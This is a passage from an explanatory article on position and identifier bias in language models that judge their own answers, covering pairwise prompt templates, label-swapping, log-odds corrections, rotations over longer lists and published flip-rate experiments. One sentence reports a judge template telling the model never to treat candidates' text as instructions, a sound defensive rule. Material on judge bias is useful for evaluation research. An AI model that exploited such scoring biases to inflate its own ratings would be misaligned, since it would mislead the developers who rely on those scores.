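# Label-swapping and fixed prompt templates in language model self-scoring

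## How a language model scores its own answers

In self-scoring, a language model rates or compares answers that it, or a copy of it, wrote. The model is the judge, and the answers are the candidates. The judge's verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality, notably the order of the candidates in the prompt and the letter that labels each one. The usual remedy is label-swapping, in which the developer runs the judge again with the order or the letters swapped and the rest of the wording unchanged, then combines the two results.

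A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because the draw is random, a developer who asks the same question eight times may get eight different answers, some better than others.

### Why developers ask the model itself

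A program can check some answers, by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. A summary or a piece of advice can't be checked this way, so a person or a model has to read and judge it.

One reason to have a model score its own answers is to choose which one to show the user. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N candidates, the judge scores them, and the user receives the top one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, spending extra computation on each query. The judge can be small. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to judge its own output and then chose among eight of its answers. Its choices were safe 98.2% of the time, compared with 99.4% when a judge about 86 times larger chose.

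The other reason is training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs records of which of two answers people prefer, and these are expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and under a cent from a frontier model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human raters with a model. In one experiment, it used the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) as both the judge and the starting point of the model in training.

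Large systems now grade their own answers too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its model of that name, describes a network that both writes and grades answers on tasks that are hard to check automatically, using only a small set of human annotations. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a copy of an audio-reasoning model compares each candidate answer with the others in its group, and the average result becomes part of the reward, the number that training is designed to increase. Such judgments are far from perfect. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent compared attempts at the same programming task, and its agreement with an outside judge was generally around 0.6 to 0.7 in macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Late in training, agreement fell somewhat.

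Much of the research on judge prompts is about judges that score other models' answers, but the formats carry over to self-scoring. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell tokens it wrote from tokens a third party supplied.

### The parts of a pairwise prompt

In pairwise scoring the judge receives two candidates together and picks the better one. A minimal prompt looks like this:

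```
Decide which answer to the question is more accurate.
Question: Why does ice float on water?
Answer A: Ice is less dense than liquid water.
Answer B: Air bubbles trapped in the ice hold it up.
Letter of the more accurate answer:
```

The first line is the instruction, which sets the criterion. The question comes next, followed by the two candidate answers. The letters A and B are identifiers that the judge can use to name its choice. The last line is the answer cue, which ends where the natural next token is one of the two letters. The prompt template is the fixed wording, with three gaps for the question and the two answers.

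Templates in use differ mostly in how much instruction they give the judge and what they let it write. The template from Lee and colleagues opens with a preamble, optionally adds a few worked examples, and ends with a cue such as "Preferred Response=". The much-copied template from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, lists criteria such as relevance and depth, asks for a short explanation before the verdict, and allows a third letter, C, for a tie. It also tells the judge to avoid position bias, the tendency to favour a slot whatever it contains, but the judges they tested with this template still showed the bias. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) asks for only a single letter. Its template also tells the judge never to treat the candidates' text as instructions, in case they contain any.

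### Reading a score from token probabilities

The simplest verdict is the letter the judge model writes. Before writing it, the model assigns a probability to each letter, and those probabilities show how close the decision was.

Software usually returns them as natural logarithms. Suppose that after the prompt about ice the log-probability of "A" is −0.36 and that of "B" is −1.56. Exponentiating gives 0.70 and 0.21. The missing 0.09 lies on tokens that are not verdicts at all. Dividing by the sum of the two removes it:

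score(A) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.70 / 0.91 = 0.77

The score for B is then 0.23. Lee and colleagues do this with the identifiers "1" and "2", using the softmax function, which exponentiates and normalises in one step. Where several tokens express the same verdict, a developer can add their probabilities first, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does for a judge that answers YES or NO. That paper calls the sampled verdict a one-bit degradation of the score, since 0.51 and 0.99 both produce the same word.

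All this assumes that the judge's first token is a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested five small open models with a prompt that required exactly one character. Three Qwen3 models would still have begun with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. The formula still returns a number in those cases, but the number is nearly worthless. On 924 such pairs, the first-token reading picked the same slot in both orders 89.7% of the time, almost always the first slot. When the researchers let the judge finish and took the verdict from its text, it picked the same slot 47.5% of the time. Accuracy barely changed in most conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs under either method. The error therefore matters most when measuring position bias.

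In Lambert's account of Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training on model-made preferences), reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly was a practice for earlier models, and judges now more commonly write an explanation before they choose. That explanation determines the choice before the judge reaches the letter. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 279 verdicts of this kind and found a median probability of 1.000 on the chosen verdict, with a minimum of 0.99998. Because these probabilities hardly vary, a developer who wants a graded score can run the judge several times and count the verdicts.

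### Scoring one answer at a time

In pointwise scoring, the judge receives a single candidate and most often rates it with a number. Zheng and colleagues have the judge write a short explanation and then give a rating from 1 to 10, while *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) asks for a value between 0.0 (certainly wrong) and 1.0 (certainly correct). Lee and colleagues take the token probability of each rating from 1 to 10, normalise these probabilities, and use them to compute a weighted average. A judge with 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9 therefore yields 7.7. They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. As a self-scoring baseline, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to grade each response individually.

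Pointwise scoring needs only eight calls for eight candidates, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 with each pair in both orders. But Zheng and colleagues warn that separate ratings can miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores may shift more than comparisons do if the judge model changes. Separate ratings did only slightly worse in their own data. On opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time in either format, excluding ties, though the ratings produced more ties.

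Kadavath and colleagues introduced a format in which the model chooses between two options instead of giving a number. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then repeats the question and shows the sampled answer under the heading "Proposed Answer", followed by "Is the proposed answer:", the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and "The proposed answer is:". The probability that the model assigns to (A) is called P(True), and it is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct.

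Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated (if it were well calibrated, 70% of the answers scored at 70% would be right). The researchers suggest that a model's own samples are close to the borderline of what the model considers valid, or that the model is overconfident about them. In support, they found that models of every size could separate right from wrong more easily in a smaller model's samples than in their own. Worked examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less with code and long mathematical solutions. With these aids, the largest model's answers that scored above 50% were correct substantially more often than its answers overall.

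A True/False prompt presents only one candidate answer, so there is no order of candidates to reverse. But its options still have labels, and in the published format "(A)" always stands for True, so a model biased towards the letter A would approve too many of its own answers. A developer can test for this by swapping "True" and "False".

### What "label" means

The word "label" has several unrelated meanings in the literature. Kadavath and colleagues use it to mean an identifier, such as "(B)". In this sense, "label bias" is identifier bias, a tendency to favour a letter or number regardless of which answer it marks.

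An authorship label is text in the prompt that states who wrote a candidate answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) label candidates "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Such labels are relevant to self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. Swapping authorship labels is a different experiment from swapping letter labels.

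A preference label is the result of the comparison, stored as a training target. A hard label records a single winner, while a soft label records probabilities, such as [0.6, 0.4] in an example from Lee and colleagues. The "label" in "label-swapping" refers to the identifier, so swapping labels does not mean reversing the recorded preference.

### Two kinds of swap

The commonest form of label-swapping is the candidate swap. The candidates change places and the letters stay where they are:

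```
Run 1, first slot    A: Ice is less dense than liquid water.
Run 1, second slot   B: Air bubbles trapped in the ice hold it up.
Run 2, first slot    A: Air bubbles trapped in the ice hold it up.
Run 2, second slot   B: Ice is less dense than liquid water.
```

After the swap, each candidate has appeared in both slots and under both letters. If the judge answers A both times, it has picked a different candidate each time, and the pair counts towards the flip rate, which is the share of pairs where the judge's pick changes. Such a flip doesn't show whether the judge favored the first slot or the letter A, because the first slot was labeled A both times.

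In an identifier swap the letters change places and the candidates stay:

```
Run 1, first slot    A: Ice is less dense than liquid water.
Run 1, second slot   B: Air bubbles trapped in the ice hold it up.
Run 2, first slot    B: Ice is less dense than liquid water.
Run 2, second slot   A: Air bubbles trapped in the ice hold it up.
```

Here only the letters differ between the runs, so a change of winner suggests that the letters caused it. In the one other possible arrangement, each candidate changes position and keeps its letter. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes all four arrangements under other names, so a reader comparing papers has to check the arrangements themselves. Its "Swap Tokens" is the candidate swap, and its "Swap Positions" moves each candidate together with its letter.

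### Combining the two runs

A fixed template ensures that nothing except the intended exchange differs between the two runs. What remains is to turn two results into one.

In the first run of the candidate swap above, the density answer was labeled A and scored 0.77. Suppose the judge picks A again in the second run, scoring it 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for the density answer, now labeled B.

One rule is to average the density answer's two probabilities, (0.77 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.585, which gives it a narrow win. *OSCAR* (2026) stresses aligning both scores to the same response before averaging, a step that is easy to get wrong. Averaging the two scores for the letter A would give 0.685, which mixes up the two candidates because A labels a different response after the swap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also averages the aligned scores and notes that each response appears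 once in each position.

A stricter rule keeps a verdict only if both runs produce the same winner, which would exclude the pair about ice. Li and colleagues object that this discards information. It does in this example, because the judge's preference was stronger at 0.77 than at 0.60. A tournament cannot drop a match, so *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps the verdict when both runs agree and picks a winner at random when they don't.

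The last rule counts a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues do. It can produce many ties that the judge never declared. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, the judge chose the "about equal" option in only 0.3% of calls, but 22.8% of matches were tied because the two orders disagreed. With hard verdicts and half a point for a tie, this rule gives a flipped pair the same score as averaging does. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* computes (w + 0.5t) / 2 from the wins w and ties t over both calls, so one win and one loss score 0.5.

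Each of these rules doubles the number of calls, and how much the extra calls help depends on the judge. One judge in *OSCAR* chose the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* detected no position bias in the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but found some in every cheaper decision model it examined as a substitute. Zheng and colleagues also mention assigning the slots at random, which needs only one call per pair. The slot preference then favours neither side on average over many pairs, but the order may still determine any single verdict.

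## What swapping cancels in theory and what it leaves

Averaging the two runs gave the density answer in the ice example a score of 0.585. Whether an unbiased judge would give the same score depends on how the order affects the verdict. A model with just two numbers can show when the scores would match and which errors swapping cannot remove.

### One quality gap and one bonus

The model uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

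Take two candidates, X and Y. Let s be the quality gap between them as the judge sees it, in log-odds, positive when X looks better. Let b be the bonus for whichever candidate sits in the first slot, under the identifier that belongs to that slot. Then:

P(X wins when first) = σ(s + b)

P(X wins when second) = σ(s − b)

The minus sign appears because Y gets the bonus in the second arrangement. A negative b means the judge favours the second slot. Statisticians have handled order effects in paired comparisons this way since the 1970s, and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to language-model judges, with a separate b for each judge.

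A judge with b = 1 picks the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time. Some fitted values are that large. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fitted 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted a position effect to paired verdicts on summaries and found about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, all favoring the second response.

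### Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities

In log-odds, the two runs give s + b and s − b. Their average is s, so the bonus cancels exactly, whatever its size. Half their difference is b. For the ice pair, 0.77 and 0.40 correspond to log-odds of 1.21 and −0.41, so s is 0.40 and b is 0.81. An unbiased judge with this quality gap would have given the density answer a probability of σ(0.40) = 0.599, slightly more than the 0.585 from averaging the probabilities.

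The shortfall is systematic. With s = 0.4 and b = 1, X wins with probability σ(1.4) = 0.802 when first and σ(−0.6) = 0.354 when second. The mean is 0.578, against an unbiased 0.599. Cai and colleagues derive the general relation:

average − 0.5 = (unbiased − 0.5) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

where t = tanh(b/2) and u = tanh(s/2). The fraction lies between 0 and 1 whenever there is a bias and a quality gap, so the average always falls on the correct side of one half and always too close to it. Here the fraction is 0.79.

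Averaging the log-odds and averaging the probabilities give the same winner for every pair of candidates, even if the model of the bias is wrong. If p and q are X's probabilities in the two orders, their log-odds add up to more than zero exactly when pq > (1 − p)(1 − q). Multiplying out the right-hand side reduces this to p + q > 1, which means the average probability is above one half.

The difference matters when someone uses the size of the score, for example as a soft preference label or to compare with a threshold for accepting an answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* describes averaging the two probabilities as removing position bias "by construction". This is true of the direction of the bias, but the scores remain compressed towards one half, so a judge with a strong slot preference looks like one with weak preferences between the answers.

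*OSCAR* derives how averaging over both orders affects a judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its preferences respond to a difference in quality. When two responses are close in quality, averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by about 1 − D², where D = tanh(b/2) is the share of equal pairs on which the judge picks the first slot minus the share on which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so averaging reduces its apparent sensitivity to about 36% of the original value. In real verdicts, averaging matched orders gave Llama-4-Scout 54% of the sensitivity estimated by modelling position explicitly, and gemma-3n-E4B 71%. The median over 15 judges was 93%, so the loss was small for most of them. Still, a developer who uses averaged verdicts to drop the least sensitive judges from a panel could drop the wrong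 ones.

The compression is also uneven, stronger for close pairs than for clear ones, which causes problems for rankings. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard tool for turning comparisons into a ranking, gives every candidate one score and sets the log-odds that one beats another equal to the difference between their scores. Suppose X leads Y by 1 and Y leads Z by 1, so X leads Z by 2, with b = 2. After averaging probabilities and converting back, the three leads become 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05. The two short leads now add up to 0.90 instead of 1.05, so no set of three scores can reproduce all three leads. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any scores once three candidates have all been compared with each other, but add that the best-fitting scores may still come close.

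### When the bias outweighs the quality gap

If b rises to 4 while s stays at 0.4, the judge picks the first of two equal answers 98% of the time. X now wins with probability 0.988 when it comes first and 0.027 when it comes second. The mean is about 0.507, which still slightly favours X.

A developer who sees only hard verdicts loses even that. The first slot's letter is more likely in both runs, so the pair ends as a tie. The same is true at b = 1, since 0.354 also means that the judge prefers Y when Y comes first. A judge that always writes its more likely letter flips whenever b is larger than s in absolute value, and the flip doesn't show how much larger. A flip rate therefore depends on both how close the pairs are and how biased the judge is, so the rates of 24% to 53% that *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports for four judges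 don't translate directly into values of b.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reach a related conclusion by another route. They asked ten models to find their own answer among two, three or five, and took only the letter from each reply. In an appendix they suppose that each option has a latent score, normally distributed with variance 1 around μ_A or μ_B, and that the option in the favoured position receives an extra β. The model picks the higher total, which gives:

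P(A wins from the favoured position) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B + β) / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores has variance 2. Apart from the shape of the curve, this is the model above with β in place of b.

Suppose B is the better option, by a gap δ. If δ is much larger than β, B usually wins even from the worse position. If δ and β are about equal, B has roughly an even chance from that position, and one swap will often produce a split. If β is much larger than δ, the option in the favoured position wins every time, and averaging over the orders gives a result no better than chance. Davidson and colleagues conclude that averaging over the orders once works only when the model is sufficiently certain of its choice, and that a strong bias limits the accuracy a model can reach in multiple-choice tests. They also point out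 that Claude 3 Opus generally favoured the last of two options but was right more often when it picked the first, as one would expect if only a large quality gap can overcome the bonus.

The ceiling applies to small numbers of hard verdicts. Exact log-odds or enough repeated sampling would still recover s = 0.4 at b = 4. The last column of this table gives the number of paired calls, one in each order, needed for X's expected lead over one half to equal two standard errors, assuming the judge samples its verdicts independently.

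| b | X wins when first | X wins when second | Mean | Paired calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.354 | 0.578 | 63 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.027 | 0.507 | 724 |

A moderate bias adds few calls here, but a large one multiplies the number of calls by nearly fifteen. Davidson and colleagues also suggest repeated sampling but say it is likely prohibitively expensive.

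Using token probabilities avoids the sampling, but the probabilities must be precise. A score that software has rounded to 1.000 has infinite log-odds, and the difference between 0.999 and 0.99998, which hardly matters on the probability scale, is 3.9 in log-odds. When a judge writes an explanation first and then puts nearly all its probability on one letter, averaging log-odds can amplify tiny errors in the recorded probabilities.

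Rating scales saturate sooner. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a five-step verdict from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better") and splits the two runs in the same way, with half the difference between them as the candidate's advantage q and half the sum as the slot bias b. With DeepSeek as the judge, the averages were q = −0.52 and b = −0.33. The paper warns of distortion near the ends of the scale. If q is 2 and b is 1, the first run should score 3 but is capped at 2. The second run scores −1, so the calculation gives q = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

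### Biases that travel with the candidate

So far b has been the same whichever candidate occupies the first slot. Suppose instead that X gains b_X from going first and Y gains b_Y. The two runs then give s + b_X and s − b_Y, and their average is:

s + (b_X − b_Y) / 2

Half the difference between the two bonuses remains after swapping. With s = 0.4, b_X = 0.5 and b_Y = 1.5, the average bonus is still 1, but the combined log-odds are −0.1, so the worse answer wins. This might happen when a long answer crowds out whatever follows it.

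Swapping can cancel a position bias even when its size varies from pair to pair. Davidson and colleagues found that the position bias of several models grew with the combined length of the two answers. Combined length is the same in both orders, so a bonus that depends only on it stays the same and cancels.

Swapping doesn't cancel a preference for the judge's own writing. If X is the judge's own answer and gets a bonus a for it, the two runs give s + a + b and s + a − b, which average to s + a. Suppose X is the weaker answer, with s = −0.4, while a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. X then has log-odds of 0.3 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so the judge picks it both times, and the strict rule that keeps only consistent verdicts keeps this wrong one.

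When the judge compares two of its own answers, both receive the self-preference term a, so it cancels. A uniform self-preference therefore doesn't affect best-of-N selection among a model's own samples. Selection can still be biased by a preference for some samples over others, such as longer ones, or by a mistaken belief that leads the model to write a wrong answer and then approve it. Both are part of s in the equations, because s was defined as the gap the judge sees.

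More comparisons don't help separate such a taste from quality. Xu and colleagues show why with a judge that likes elaborate answers. If the quality score of every elaborate answer goes up by some amount δ and the judge's assumed liking for elaboration goes down by the same δ, every predicted win probability stays the same. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, any assumed strength of the liking fit the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't change that. Slot bias doesn't have this problem, because the same pair can be shown in either order. Style is part of the answer itself, so to measure the liking, Xu and colleagues had to present the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, which changed the style but not the quality.

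*OSCAR* contains the same argument for a judge's preference for its own model family. Take one candidate and one judge from each of two families, and suppose both judges rate the two candidates equal in both orders. The candidates may be equally good, or one may be better by a full unit of log-odds, with its own family's judge too harsh on it and the other judge too generous to its own candidate, each by exactly enough to hide the difference. No swap can distinguish these cases, but a judge from a third family can if it favours neither candidate's family. Whether judges do prefer their own family, and by how much, is an empirical question for the experiments on authorship labels.

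The result also depends on what the developer swaps. The bonus b combines the effects of the slot and the letter, and an identifier swap leaves the slot's effect in the average. Li and colleagues' CalibraEval and similar methods correct for the letters in other ways.

### Lists of more than two options

A judge can also pick the best of K options from a single list. Each slot j has its own bonus b_j, each option i has a quality c_i, and the probability of choosing option i in slot j is proportional to e^(c_i + b_j). When K is greater than 2, two runs can't put every option in every slot, so a developer has to choose which orders to run.

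Using all of them is the most thorough choice and soon becomes impossible. Cyclic rotation is the usual economy: the first option moves to the end of the list, and the process repeats until every option has occupied every slot once. It leaves the neighbours nearly unchanged. Balanced permutations, which statisticians know as Williams designs, also ensure that every option directly follows every other option equally often. With options P, Q, R and S:

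```
Cyclic rotations        Balanced permutations
P Q R S                 P Q S R
Q R S P                 Q R P S
R S P Q                 R S Q P
S P Q R                 S P R Q
```

On the left, Q comes directly after P in three of the four lists. On the right, this happens in only one list, and the same is true for every other ordered pair. This balance requires no extra calls when the number of options is even, but the standard construction doubles the calls when it is odd.

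| Scheme | Calls for K options | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | K! | 24 | 120 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cyclic rotations | K | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Balanced permutations | K if even, 2K if odd | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Every pair in both orders | K(K − 1) | 12 | 20 | 380 |

Another option is to sample orders at random. Davidson and colleagues ran both orders of every pair, but for lists of three and five they sampled 30 random permutations per question. Random sampling balances how often each item appears in each position only on average.

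Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, needed rotations to get any usable reading. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and tested them on questions with four possible actions, one of which complied with a written constitution. The models chose the first letter about 95% of the time, whatever it stood for. The researchers therefore read the log-probability of each letter under all four rotations and added up the four values that belonged to the same option:

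total(o) = ℓ₀[o] + ℓ₁[(o − 1) mod 4] + ℓ₂[(o − 2) mod 4] + ℓ₃[(o − 3) mod 4]

Here o is the option's number from 0 to 3, ℓ_r[j] is the log-probability of the letter in slot j under rotation r, and "mod 4" wraps the slot number around when it drops below zero. The option with the highest total is the model's answer.

A made-up example shows how this recovers a choice from such a lopsided model. Suppose Q is better than each of the other three options by 0.5, and the first slot carries a bonus of 4. The first letter then gets about 97% of the probability when Q is in that slot and 94% when another option is. Hard verdicts produce a four-way tie because each option wins once. In the sum, every option receives the bonus once, so Q finishes ahead by 4 × 0.5 = 2. Averaging probabilities instead gives Q 0.263 and each of the others 0.246. An unbiased judge would have given Q 0.355.

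Minder and colleagues state that the sum cancels the slot preference exactly. This holds if each slot's bonus stays the same in all four rotations, whichever option is there. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves it under that condition. Each option's log-probability is the option's own term, c_i, plus the bonus of its slot, minus a normalising term shared by all options in the same list. Over K rotations each option is in each slot once, so the bonuses and normalising terms change every option's total by the same amount. The differences between the totals therefore depend only on c_i.

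With more than two options, averaging probabilities and averaging their logarithms can produce different winners. Suppose one option has probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10 over three rotations, and a rival has 0.06, 0.46 and 0.46. The first has the higher mean probability, at 0.37 against 0.33, but the rival has the higher mean logarithm. Averaging logarithms penalises an option heavily for one very low probability, which is correct if the slot caused the low value but wrong if it was noise.

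Zhang and colleagues tested rotations on eleven open models sorting texts into one of 20 categories. Accuracy rose on all eleven, by 7.2 points on average for banking queries and 5.9 for newsgroup posts. The change was smaller with fewer options. On a public benchmark with two to six options per item, it was 0.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Twenty calls per decision is a lot, so the same researchers use a stopping rule to reduce the number. The software tries widely spaced rotations first and stops once the leading option is far enough ahead in average log-probability. They set the threshold on unlabelled examples, then checked on fresh ones whether the early answer would differ from the full answer in fewer than 1% of cases. Two of the four combinations of model and task passed, one using an average of 10.6 rotations out of 18 and the other 9.0 out of 20.

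They also suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them. Every listing then leads to the same prompts, so the order in which the user listed the options can't affect the result. However, an option that benefits from its alphabetical neighbours will keep benefiting.

### Estimating the order effect

Instead of cancelling b, a developer can estimate it and subtract it. Cai and colleagues add it to a Bradley–Terry model, so that the log-odds that judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j are:

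s_i − s_j + b_k if i comes first, and s_i − s_j − b_k if i comes second

A single fit to all of the judge's verdicts then estimates the scores s and the bonus b_k. The candidates here are language models, each with many answers, and the scores rank them. A judge without slot bias may still disagree with people, so a further step uses a small number of human votes to adjust the ranking towards human preferences.

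The fit doesn't need every pair in both orders. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y first against Z, and Z first against X. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality gaps around the circle and leaves 3b. The fit does fail for some designs. For example, if a new model's answers always come first and an old model's always come second, a high win rate may be due to the model or to the slot, and more verdicts of the same kind won't settle which. Cai and colleagues give a general test based on such circles, the shortest of which is one pair in both orders.

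One experiment used five order-sensitive judges and three sets of human preference data, with all the verdicts from one order and only 5% of the swapped ones. Rankings from the model with an order term stayed stable, while a fit that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse. Estimating the order effect can therefore save nearly half the calls that a full swap needs.

The fitted model makes a stronger assumption than swapping does. A swap removes a pair's bonus whatever its size, as long as it is the same in both orders. The model has one b per judge, so if a pair's true bonus differs from b, the difference stays in that pair's score. Cai and colleagues simulated this by letting the bonus vary between pairs with a standard deviation of up to 1. The typical error in the estimated b grew from 0.039 to 0.114, and for one version of their method the agreement with the true ranking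 (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.978 to 0.932. The deviations largely average out over many comparisons, but they can't when a developer is choosing between two answers to one question, so the second call is probably worth making in that case.

### Whether real biases are additive

Everything above assumes that the effects of quality and slot add in log-odds. A single swap can't test this, because it gives two numbers for two unknowns, so some s and b will fit any result perfectly. Comparing three candidates, A, B and C, in pairs and in both orders gives six numbers for three unknowns (two quality gaps and one bonus), so the results can contradict the assumption. If it holds, the bonus should be the same for all three pairs, and the quality gap between A and C should equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

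*OSCAR* offers some support for the model at the level of whole judges. It estimated each judge's slot bias on one set of questions, then used the formula 1 − D² to predict the judge's apparent loss of sensitivity on another set. Across 15 judges, predicted and observed losses correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Three other judges, including the one that nearly always picked the first response, had no usable ratio. Because these results are averages over many pairs, they can fit the formula even if individual pairs do not.

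The results are less favourable for long lists. In Zhang and colleagues' test, reversing a list of 20 options after averaging over all rotations still changed 13.8% of answers for banking queries and 18.3% for newsgroup posts, down from about 33% for both before averaging. If the biases were additive, it would have changed none. On a task with two options, the figure necessarily fell from 18% to zero, because reversing two options is the same as rotating them.

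One likely reason is that a model's reading of each option depends on the options before it. Zhang and colleagues tried to make the order irrelevant by blocking the model's attention between options, but accuracy on an 18-option task dropped from 63.3% to 4.2%, below the 5.6% expected from guessing. Davidson and colleagues' results also suggest that the bonus depends on the list, since Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no slot preference between two answers but strongly favoured the last of three or five. A value of b measured on pairs may therefore be of little use for longer lists.

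## Experiments that reverse the order of two answers

A researcher can test a judge for position bias by measuring its flip rate, without knowing which answers are better. Zheng and colleagues popularised this check in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. GPT-3.5 answered each opening question twice, and three judges compared the two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because two samples from the same model are often about equally good.

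Those judges are long out of date, but the design is still standard. Later studies add controls for chance, answer length and prompt layout.

### Bias or chance

A model that samples its verdict may answer differently when the same prompt runs twice, so a change after a swap may have nothing to do with order. A researcher has to repeat the identical prompt to see how often the verdict changes without a swap.

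*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that included this reversal, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with those of one fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B, in both orders, for a total of 4,800 prompts. On DevBench, a set of software design tasks, the opponent was a human and each judge received 2,240 prompts. The study uses three measures.

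To measure repetition stability, the researchers give each judge a sample of prompts three times at temperature 1 (ordinary sampling). For each prompt, they calculate the share of verdicts that match the most common one. They then average these shares across prompts, so a judge that never changes its verdict on a repeated prompt scores 1.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. If only two verdicts are possible, it equals 1 minus the flip rate.

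Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. It runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to 1 for one that always picks the second. The published formula weights two counts and rescales the result, but it simplifies. If r pairs went to the second slot twice and p pairs to the first slot twice, the weighted difference is:

r × r / (r + p) − p × p / (r + p) = r − p

Preference fairness is r − p divided by the number of pairs. A score near 0 can mean that the judge rarely flips, or that it flips often but about equally in both directions.

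Most judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. But even a judge that chose at random would average 0.75, because three calls with two possible verdicts either all agree, which scores 1, or split two to one, which scores 0.67. In a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs of calls disagree, so the rate at which two identical calls disagree is 2 × (1 − stability). This rate can be compared with the rate at which the two orders disagree. The two rates should match for a judge without slot bias, because swapping the answers is then just another repeat.

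| Judge on MT-Bench | Repetition stability | Identical calls disagree (estimate) | The two orders disagree | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 0.01 |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 0.93 | 14% | 41% | 0.32 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% | 0.18 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 24% | −0.04 |

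The estimates are rough, because the repeats covered only a sample of the pairs and a tie option would shift them slightly, but they support the conclusion for most judges. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict on a repeat, so nearly all of its 24% inconsistency must come from the order. For o1-mini, a reasoning model, chance alone could account for most of the inconsistency.

GPT-4's verdicts changed three times as often when the answers were swapped as when the comparison was repeated unchanged, but the changes favoured neither slot overall. Such a judge favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Slot preference also depends on the task. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 0.01 for fairness on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while Claude-3-Haiku scored 0.18 and 0.75. The fitted models above use a single bias value per judge, which would miss this variation unless the developer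 fitted it separately for each kind of task.

Four of the judges also chose the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 on pairs to 0.68, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some drop is expected, because three verdicts have to agree instead of two.

### Summaries of equal length

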